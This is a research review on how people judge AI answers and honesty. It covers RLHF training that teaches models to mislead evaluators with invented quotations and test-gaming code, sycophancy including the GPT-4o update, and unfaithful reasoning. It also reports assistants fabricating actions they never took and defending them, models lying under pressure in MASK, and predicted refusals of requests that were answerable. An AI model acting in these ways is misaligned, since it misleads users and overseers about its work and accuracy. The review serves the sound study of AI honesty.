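| | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording | Discrimination: model | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

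Each participant saw a mixture of styles, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings in which the style happened to match the model's confidence, so no participant used an assistant whose wording always did. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the improvement but doesn't account for all of it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations.

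Telling a model to sound unsure can change what it writes as well as how it sounds. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question with A, but when told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by giving D as the correct answer. Readers might therefore have been reacting to a muddled argument. But the improvement was similar in another experiment, with 81 people, in which the model reworded its original explanation to sound more or less sure.

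Knowing when to doubt the model did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that the model may be wrong is useful mainly to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert, and the participants could do neither.

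### Slightly better than guessing

With ordinary explanations, people in these experiments trusted right answers somewhat more than wrong ones, even though most of them could not have answered the questions alone. Their discrimination was about 0.59 or 0.60 for every model. In earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite, online workers without specialist knowledge got about 35% of similar multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

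People who believe they know a topic may not be better at judging answers about it, though actual knowledge should help. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% scored 0.600 for discrimination with GPT-3.5, against 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. How easily an answer can be checked seems to matter more. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people to judge models' answers in five areas. People caught most errors in easy additions and in many anagrams, where anyone can compare the letters. They often accepted wrong answers to questions about geography and science, and in tasks such as reformatting data, even when they would have recognised the question as hard.

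### How training can reward looking right

Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model with useful information about its own errors writes explanations that hide it. The first is that once the model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. The second is that learning from human feedback has favoured detailed, confident explanations because raters like them.

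Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second hypothesis directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and separately measured how correctness and human approval changed. The two can diverge because having experts check every training example would be too expensive. Developers instead train a *reward model*, a program that imitates the ratings of ordinary people, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. If raters approve of assertive, long or flattering answers, the reward model will score them highly, and the language model can raise its score without getting more answers right.

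In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of similar arguments. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they were allowed to run it.

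| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 for the general reward. In the task-specific case, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model's training. They were still trying, as they used the full three minutes per question both before and after that training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

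The evaluators' comments show how training changed the models' answers. Before training, the model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent. When it wrongly argued that open-access publishing would raise publishers' income, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

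The programming result is partly a consequence of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They had evidence that this resembled human checking, but a model trained to pass simple tests will naturally learn to pass them. The general reward used for question answering is closer to what developers use. The time limit also matters, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. Still, users often check answers no more carefully than that. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than training itself.

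These models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and developers now have other ways to reward correctness, such as computer-checked proofs. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), suggests that the pressure extends beyond reading passages and code. Training on human feedback increased the share of responses with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test where the assistant gave product advice, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

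### From no answer to a wrong answer

A model can also look more competent simply by answering more often. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. They asked each question in 15 phrasings and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, meaning the reply gave no real answer.

Larger models, and models with further training to follow instructions, were correct more often. But that further training also increased wrong answers, because avoidance fell faster than correctness rose. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. The researchers measured this with the share of failures that were wrong answers:

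wrong share of failures = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + avoidant)

In a hypothetical example, an early model might answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and give no usable answer to the other 50. Its successor might answer 60 correctly and 38 wrongly, and give no usable answer to 2. The successor is twice as accurate, but its users see nearly twice as many wrong answers. Among the questions each model fails to answer correctly, the share with wrong answers rises from 29% to 95%.

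Much of the early models' avoidance was text that didn't answer the question, rather than an admission of their limits, because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. When later models did avoid a question, they more often explained that they didn't know. But even useless text has an advantage for users, because nobody mistakes it for an answer.

Models also made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but seldom became more likely to decline them. No model was reliable at any level of difficulty, except GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easier science questions. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples can't show how common the faults are.

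*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reports that most leading models still seldom declined factual questions, and so gave more false answers than they needed to. It also explains why developers might accept this. In published tests of factual questions, models' confidence signals mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With a signal of that quality, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong can cut the rate to 5% only by also withholding more than half of its right answers. Users would notice the missing answers at once, but would not have noticed many of the errors.

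### Tests since 2025

Readers show the same weakness in newer experiments, though most of these are small and some still use old models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

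*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested *reasoning traces*, the running text of their working that many current models show before the answer. People who saw the traces, or explanations written after the answer, judged more answers to be correct than people who saw neither. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had a reason to be careful. Each group had 25 people, so the study can't show much about which kind of explanation is most persuasive.

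*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) covered English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models often worded wrong answers with certainty, and people's reliance on these answers varied by language but was high in all five.

Steyvers and colleagues set the model's wording themselves, using its probabilities. Models did worse when they chose their own hedges in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025). A phrase such as "fairly certain" did not reliably match one level of accuracy, and the order of phrases from least to most certain changed from one set of questions to another. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that the confidence models state has more to do with how committed they are to an answer than with whether it is right. Someone who reads "I'm certain" as a probability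 is therefore relying on a scale that the model doesn't use consistently.

### Links that nobody checks

Many assistants now link to their sources. A link should be better evidence than a confident tone, because the reader can follow it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether people use links this way. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

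One group saw the answers with clickable links and another saw the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.091 points. In some answers, the researchers had secretly replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted those answers only 0.021 points less than answers whose links all worked and were relevant, a difference well within chance. Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each page but showed no sign of noticing the faulty links. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations.

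The effect is small, under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from different people, which made the result look more certain than it was. When the researchers checked it by repeatedly shuffling people between groups, they got a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 3% of the time.

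Li and Aral's experiment showed that people give credit for the presence of sources without checking them. It did not test whether people believe false answers, since a faulty link did not make the text above it false, and the other links in the answer still worked. Not checking is still risky because the answers contained errors of their own. Google's reply about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article on how governments fight *deflation*.

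Another group saw coloured highlighting, with green for statements where Google had found similar content online and orange for those where it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Li and Aral present this as a drawback of making uncertainty visible, whether the AI's confidence is high or low. But trust was 0.338 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours, so most of the fall came from the orange-only version. The researchers had confirmed that there was conflicting evidence for the claims marked orange, so people who trusted those answers less were responding to a real warning.

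## How do people judge whether a model is honest?

People judge a model's honesty by the cues they use with one another, such as whether it takes their side, seems kind, sounds impartial and explains its reasoning. They rely on these cues because, although they can check a link by clicking on it, they have no similar way to check whether a model's statement matches what the model itself represents as true.

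### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people react to sycophancy when they want advice about a quarrel. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

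In two of the experiments, 804 and 801 people imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version that agreed with the forum. In the remaining experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat some users' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and other users' actions as the opposite.

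People in the live chat rated the agreeing model 9% higher for the quality of its replies and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also gave it 8% more *performance trust*, which covers capability and reliability, and 9% more *moral trust*, which includes whether the model is truthful and genuine. Compared with people who had talked to the critical model, those who had talked to the agreeing model were about one point surer on a seven-point scale that they had been right in the quarrel, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

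Participants often did not recognise the agreement as flattery. Some called the agreeing model "objective" and "fair", but Cheng and colleagues found such descriptions about as common for the critical model, so they couldn't help anyone tell the two apart. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, agreement swayed participants more when they rated the adviser as objective. They gave that rating after reading the advice, though, so being persuaded may have made the adviser seem more objective.

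These experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether participants rewarded agreement or penalized criticism. In the live chat, the critical model was no more honest than the agreeing one, since both verdicts were set before the participant told the story. A person who distrusted a chatbot that condemned whatever they had done may have judged it quite well. The imagined disputes are better evidence that participants misjudged honesty, because there the critical reply at least matched the forum's conclusion.

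In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas: the ordinary default for comparison, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, and two that flattered the user mildly or strongly. All four scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary exam questions, so the personas hardly affected what the model knew. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, final accuracy was 82% for the objective persona, 60% for the default, 45% for the mild flatterer and 9% for the strong one.

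Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the personas. They rated their trust in the objective persona at 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the default. They did not trust either flattering persona significantly more than the default. This suggests that disagreement lowered trust more than extra flattery raised it. However, in separate tests the default already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, which may have been as much agreement as people wanted.

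The participants discussed matters of opinion, so they never saw the objective persona hold on to a correct fact while the others gave way. The instructions also changed its tone, not just its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain therefore can't say whether people would still prefer the default if they saw it abandon right answers. They found only that the persona that best withstood pressure was not the one people trusted most.

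Disagreement can also look like bias. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people talk to chatbots, mostly about divisive political issues. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, explains that the sycophantic chatbots had instructions to affirm the participant's view and the disagreeable ones had instructions to question it. Both kinds were therefore set up to take a side, but people noticed this mainly when the chatbot opposed their own view.

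### Does a warning help?

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount sycophancy when they are warned about it. They had 2,610 people talk about conflicts in their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, which lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11, compared with no banner.

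People who saw the warning were also slightly less convinced that they had been in the right, but the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations and could easily be chance. The title's conclusion that warnings don't reduce the influence of sycophantic AI is stronger than this result supports. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and their data were compatible with an effect as large as 0.19. The warning may not have changed how people judged their own conduct, or it may have helped about as much as it changed their view of the chatbot.

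### The ChatGPT update that users liked

A company that relies on such ratings can end up releasing a sycophantic model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

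OpenAI had combined several changes that looked useful on their own. One gave the model an extra reward in training for replies similar to those users had given a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

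Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement quoted by 9to5Mac, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

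The testers' unease was a better guide than the users' approval, but the episode doesn't show that ordinary users can't detect flattery. OpenAI, which was monitoring user feedback among other signals, concluded within two days of the full release that something was wrong. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one reply, and people may take longer to notice that a model praises all their ideas.

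Excessive flattery can also make people trust a chatbot less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination inauthentic or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues found a milder effect in one of their imagined-dispute experiments, where agreement raised moral trust less when the reply was chatty and warm than when it was machine-like.

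### Warmth

People judge one another partly by warmth, meaning how friendly and well-intentioned someone seems. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked whether warmth and accuracy go together in language models. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

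The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The estimated average rise, after adjusting for differences between tasks and models, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 10 to 30 points. The gap did widen to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

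The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and arithmetic, apart from one drop in the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The training therefore seems to have changed how the models answered certain questions more than what they could do. To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better.

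In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth was the cause. They trained models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and also trained a version on the original, unaltered replies. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the misconceptions test fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the warm replies or the original ones. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between old chat conversations and short factual test questions. Their training set was about ten times as large as the earlier study's, which may be why accuracy fell even with neutral replies, when the earlier cold models had shown little decline.

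Instructing a model to be warm had mixed effects in their tests. GPT-4o mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, while Llama's school mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, probably because the long instruction also made it reason more carefully. So warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy, but neither team found a general reason to treat it as a sign of accuracy.

All of these results concern models. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides evidence about people. In the study, 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot offered each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, in either a warm or a neutral style. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

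People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), making a chatbot warmer also raised people's ratings of its competence, but by less than a fifth as much as making it behave more competently did.

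Yazan's team fixed the number of wrong answers in advance, so their warm chatbot was no less accurate than the neutral one. A product trained to be warm could make more errors, and users could also accept more of them. No experiment covered here measured both effects in the same system.

### Reasoning on the screen

Many models display reasoning before an answer, and users can see it as private notes in which the model would have no reason to pretend. In the small experiment described earlier, seeing this reasoning led people to judge more answers to be correct.

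How far users can trust the reasoning depends on its *faithfulness*, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't yet read that process directly with much confidence, so they look for signs of a mismatch.

One way to test a model's stated reasoning is to plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the researchers ask again with a note that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model now reliably answers C, the note probably influenced it. If its reasoning supports C without mentioning the note, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. Another method is to ask opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both,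 with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers by comparing the rivers correctly. A third method is to cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake in it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on those steps.

Models trained to reason at length do better on these tests than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison used only hints about what the user believed and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* planted no hints and similarly concluded that reasoning models are more faithful, but not entirely so. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how faithful current models are.

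Users can seldom repeat such tests from the text on the screen. Each argument about the rivers may look fine alone, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares them. *Lie to Me* also reports that models can appear faithful while omitting important factors, and that how easily observers can monitor their reasoning varies sharply between model families. According to another study it cites, visible answers may be a worse guide than the reasoning behind them.

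Unfaithful reasoning isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model may have no accurate representation of what changed its answer and so nothing to conceal. But the tests show that displayed reasoning can be incomplete even when every line is sensible, so users can't treat it as a complete record of how the model decided.

### Explanations for false claims

*Deceptive explanations* are a separate danger because, unlike in those studies, someone sets up an AI system to justify a falsehood. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) distinguishes a system that writes a false headline, one that misclassifies a headline, and one that also gives a reason for the wrong classification. It reports that deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

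This conflicts with the common view that explanations make AI more transparent, though that view has some support. The same paper cites research in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true and made them rely less on AI. But a reader needs to know whether an explanation is honest before it can help in that way, and a language model can write a detailed justification for a false claim about as easily as for a true one.

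Better-supported arguments can mislead as well. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), earlier findings suggest that models persuade people largely by supplying a lot of relevant evidence, a method that works for accurate beliefs and might work as well for false ones. In one experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the facts a sycophantic chatbot offered from the validation it gave. The validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation, but the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Someone could have checked each of those facts, found nothing wrong, and still come away with a distorted picture.

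### Honesty when the facts check out

The MASK benchmark, which compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure, gives researchers a way round this problem. Imagine that a manufacturer has recalled a heater because it catches fire, and that a shop has told its assistant to protect sales. A customer asks whether there has been a recall. There are four possibilities:

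| Model's answer when asked neutrally | What it tells the customer | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled | Not recalled | No | No |
| Not recalled | Not recalled | No | Yes |
| Not recalled | Recalled | Yes | No |

A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant about a product recall can call the manufacturer to check whether the answer was accurate, but not whether it was honest. If the assistant denied the recall, it may have been lying or simply out of date. If it confirmed the recall, it was probably honest, but that doesn't show what it would do when the truth would cost the shop more. To judge its honesty, the customer would need the answer the model gives without the shop's instructions, but customers usually can't see or remove those instructions.

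MASK contains more than 1,500 such situations, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts into six kinds. In one kind, the model's standing instructions privately give it the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, much as in the heater example. Others test whether it repeats a falsehood it has already told, makes up statistics, continues a draft that contains false claims or writes disinformation on request. In some of these cases, the person asking already knows the text will be false, so if the model deceives anyone, it is other readers. A low score therefore does not measure how often a model lies to its users.

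Shi and colleagues used 125 MASK questions in their study of warmth. After their tests with old chat conversations, they built a smaller training set that matched the kinds of task they tested. One version made every reply warm, while the other used warmth only for emotional support and was direct, firm or professional elsewhere.

| | Accuracy on common misconceptions, before → after warm training | Honesty on MASK, before → after warm training | Honesty after training with varied tone |
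|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 74% | 50% → 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% → 80% | 31% → 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% → 73% | 68% → 55% | 62% |

Warm training barely changed accuracy, which supports the researchers' argument that warmth needn't make a model worse at facts. But under pressure, all three models became less honest than they had been before and than the versions with a varied tone. With only 125 questions, the difference between the two DeepSeek versions could be chance. This training set also had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so warmth may not explain the whole fall in honesty. Someone who tested the warm Llama model only on factual questions would have found it as accurate as before and missed that it now contradicted itself much more often when given a reason to.

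## Can a model be asked what it can do or why it did something?

Users can ask a model about itself instead of guessing from its manner. They ask whether it can open a link, whether it really ran a program or why it deleted a file. A statement a model makes about its own abilities, actions, reasons or limits is called a *self-report*. Asking works fairly well between people because they usually remember what they did, but a model has no such memory to draw on unless the relevant facts are in the text it is reading.

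### What an assistant can read about itself

Suppose a user asks an assistant why it recommended a hotel. The software adds the question to the conversation and sends the whole text to the model, which generates an explanation the same way it generated the recommendation. The model doesn't consult a log of the computation behind the recommendation. If the user had asked for somewhere near the station, the model may generate the answer that it chose the hotel for its location. This may be true, but anyone reading the conversation could have offered the same explanation.

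An assistant has better grounds for some self-reports than for others. Its input normally contains its standing instructions, a list of any tools it can use and the current chat. The input of an *agent*, an assistant that can take actions such as running commands, also includes the commands it has run and what they returned. For most other facts about itself, a model relies on its training, which includes plenty of text about older models but not how a company will later set up the product. It also can't detect a filter that blocks its reply after the reply is written. Chance also affects self-reports. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its abilities slightly differently each time someone asks.

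It is harder for a model to report why it did something than which tools it has, and even the reasoning that some models display can leave out what changed the answer. In one conversation from 2023 or 2024, a user asked an assistant why its count of a neural network's parameters differed from the result of the script it had supplied. The assistant replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", an explanation people often give for their own mistakes, although no human had done the calculation.

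### Asking for things the assistant can't do

That conversation comes from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. They could tell which abilities were missing because the chat website's code is public. The website sent the model only the model's name, the conversation so far and a few settings, and provided no web access, file uploads or way to run code.

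In a version of the study extended in 2026, the researchers screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. Language models flagged possible cases, and at least one researcher read every flagged conversation. After the team removed duplicates and chats partly in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 contained at least one request that assumed a missing ability. The researchers sorted these requests into eight kinds, four of which were common:

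| What the request assumed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| It works like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The other four were rare. Users expected the assistant to remember an earlier chat (8 conversations), act on their own computer (7), know about software newer than its training data (6) or wipe the session when given a command such as "clear" (5).

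A request doesn't prove what the user believes about the model, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because people also try things to see what happens. The calculator category is the least certain because GPT-4 could do many sums without a calculator, and someone who types "what is 9+10" may have no view about how the model gets the answer.

### Five kinds of response

The assistant explicitly refused in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The researchers counted refusals by searching its replies for phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed vaguer admissions. Some refusals gave the wrong reason.

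Besides refusing, the assistant sometimes answered with a qualification. When users wanted a program to extract data from a web page, it invented names for the page's elements and said they might need changing. It also sometimes steered users to a different task, as when someone asked for 56 to the power of 79 times 9,206 and received a Python script. At other times it attempted the task without mentioning any limits. It told one user that the Earth's temperature was about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is 255, and the user went on to the next problem.

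In the fifth kind, *fabricated compliance*, the assistant claims to have done something it cannot do. One user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the assistant confirmed that it had set one. Another asked which of 11 numbers added up to 389. The assistant wrote a program and displayed its supposed output, two sets of numbers that did add up to 389 but included a 6 and a 14 that weren't on the user's list. Other users got summaries of web pages the assistant had never opened. In April 2023, Willison was seeing this fault "catching people out every day".

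A fabrication can also make a model's later explanation misleading. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The assistant guessed some of the column names, and the program failed. When the user pasted in the error message, the assistant replied that the columns did not seem to exist and advised checking the dataset, without mentioning that it had made the names up.

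Persistent questioning sometimes got a model to admit that it had made something up. In a chess-like game, a user told the assistant to choose a rook's moves by calling a random function, and it reported the numbers the function had "returned". When the user later asked whether it had made them up, it conceded that they were "purely hypothetical examples". But a sycophantic model might make the same concession about something it really had done. Questioning can also fail to get an admission. O'Brien and colleagues cite a technical report that found OpenAI's o3 frequently made up actions and defended them elaborately when users challenged it.

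### Why some mistakes last

WildChat has no user accounts, so the researchers counted each IP address as one person. Of the 144 people counted this way who asked the assistant to read something online, 26 did so in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who asked for an image or other non-text output asked twice.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users correct their beliefs about an assistant when they can see it fail. If no picture appears, the user learns that the assistant can't draw. But an invented summary of a web page looks just like a real one, so a user can keep sending links for months. They also offer another explanation that would produce the same logs: people whose requests visibly failed may have left for another product, while those who received fabrications had more reason to come back.

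A third possibility is that some users came back because the assistant had guessed correctly. When one person asked for a program to analyse the well-known Titanic passenger dataset, the assistant used the right column names, presumably because it had seen many such programs in training. Someone who shares a link and gets working code has little reason to ask whether the assistant opened the link.

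The difference in refusal rates is also partly due to how the researchers labelled the conversations. If a user asked for a plot and seemed happy to receive code for drawing one, the researchers didn't count the request as a misconception. This rule removed many image requests that had ended without a refusal, but it didn't apply to requests to read web pages.

Some of these misconceptions would now be correct. In 2023, OpenAI added a tool for running Python to ChatGPT, first as an option for paying users of GPT-4 and later by default. But the same model may have web search in one product and not in another, and the two chat boxes can look identical.

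### Predicting a refusal

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, April 2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals, using 300 requests that ranged from harmless questions about sensitive topics to clearly dangerous ones. Each request came in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

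| | Correct predictions, all requests | Requests it usually answered but sometimes refused | Requests it usually refused but sometimes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The overall scores are well above chance, though many of the requests were easy to predict. Sonnet 4's published error rates imply that it refused a little under a quarter of the requests, so it would have scored about 77% by predicting that it would never refuse.

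The last two columns are less impressive than they look, because a model could score 67% by always predicting its more common response. Each request had three wordings, so a request that a model "usually" answered is one it answered twice and refused once. The two Claude models beat 67%, GPT-5.2 roughly matched it and Llama did no better than that. When their behaviour depended on the wording, GPT-5.2 and Llama showed almost no ability to predict which wordings they would refuse.

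Gondil measured how well the models told the two outcomes apart with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the four models scored between 2.40 and 3.51. Llama scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 (3.29 against 3.25) even though its predictions were much less accurate, because Llama predicted refusals far too readily. Sonnet 4 had a milder form of this bias. Of its 63 errors, 60 were predicted refusals that didn't happen, so more than a fifth of the refusals it predicted were false alarms. When Sonnet 4 told users it would decline a request, they would often have done well to make the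 request anyway.

The confidence ratings were useful for only some of the models. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating 85% of the time and was right in 98.3% of those cases. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at that rating, and GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at full confidence. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, because it often declined part of a request and helped with the rest.

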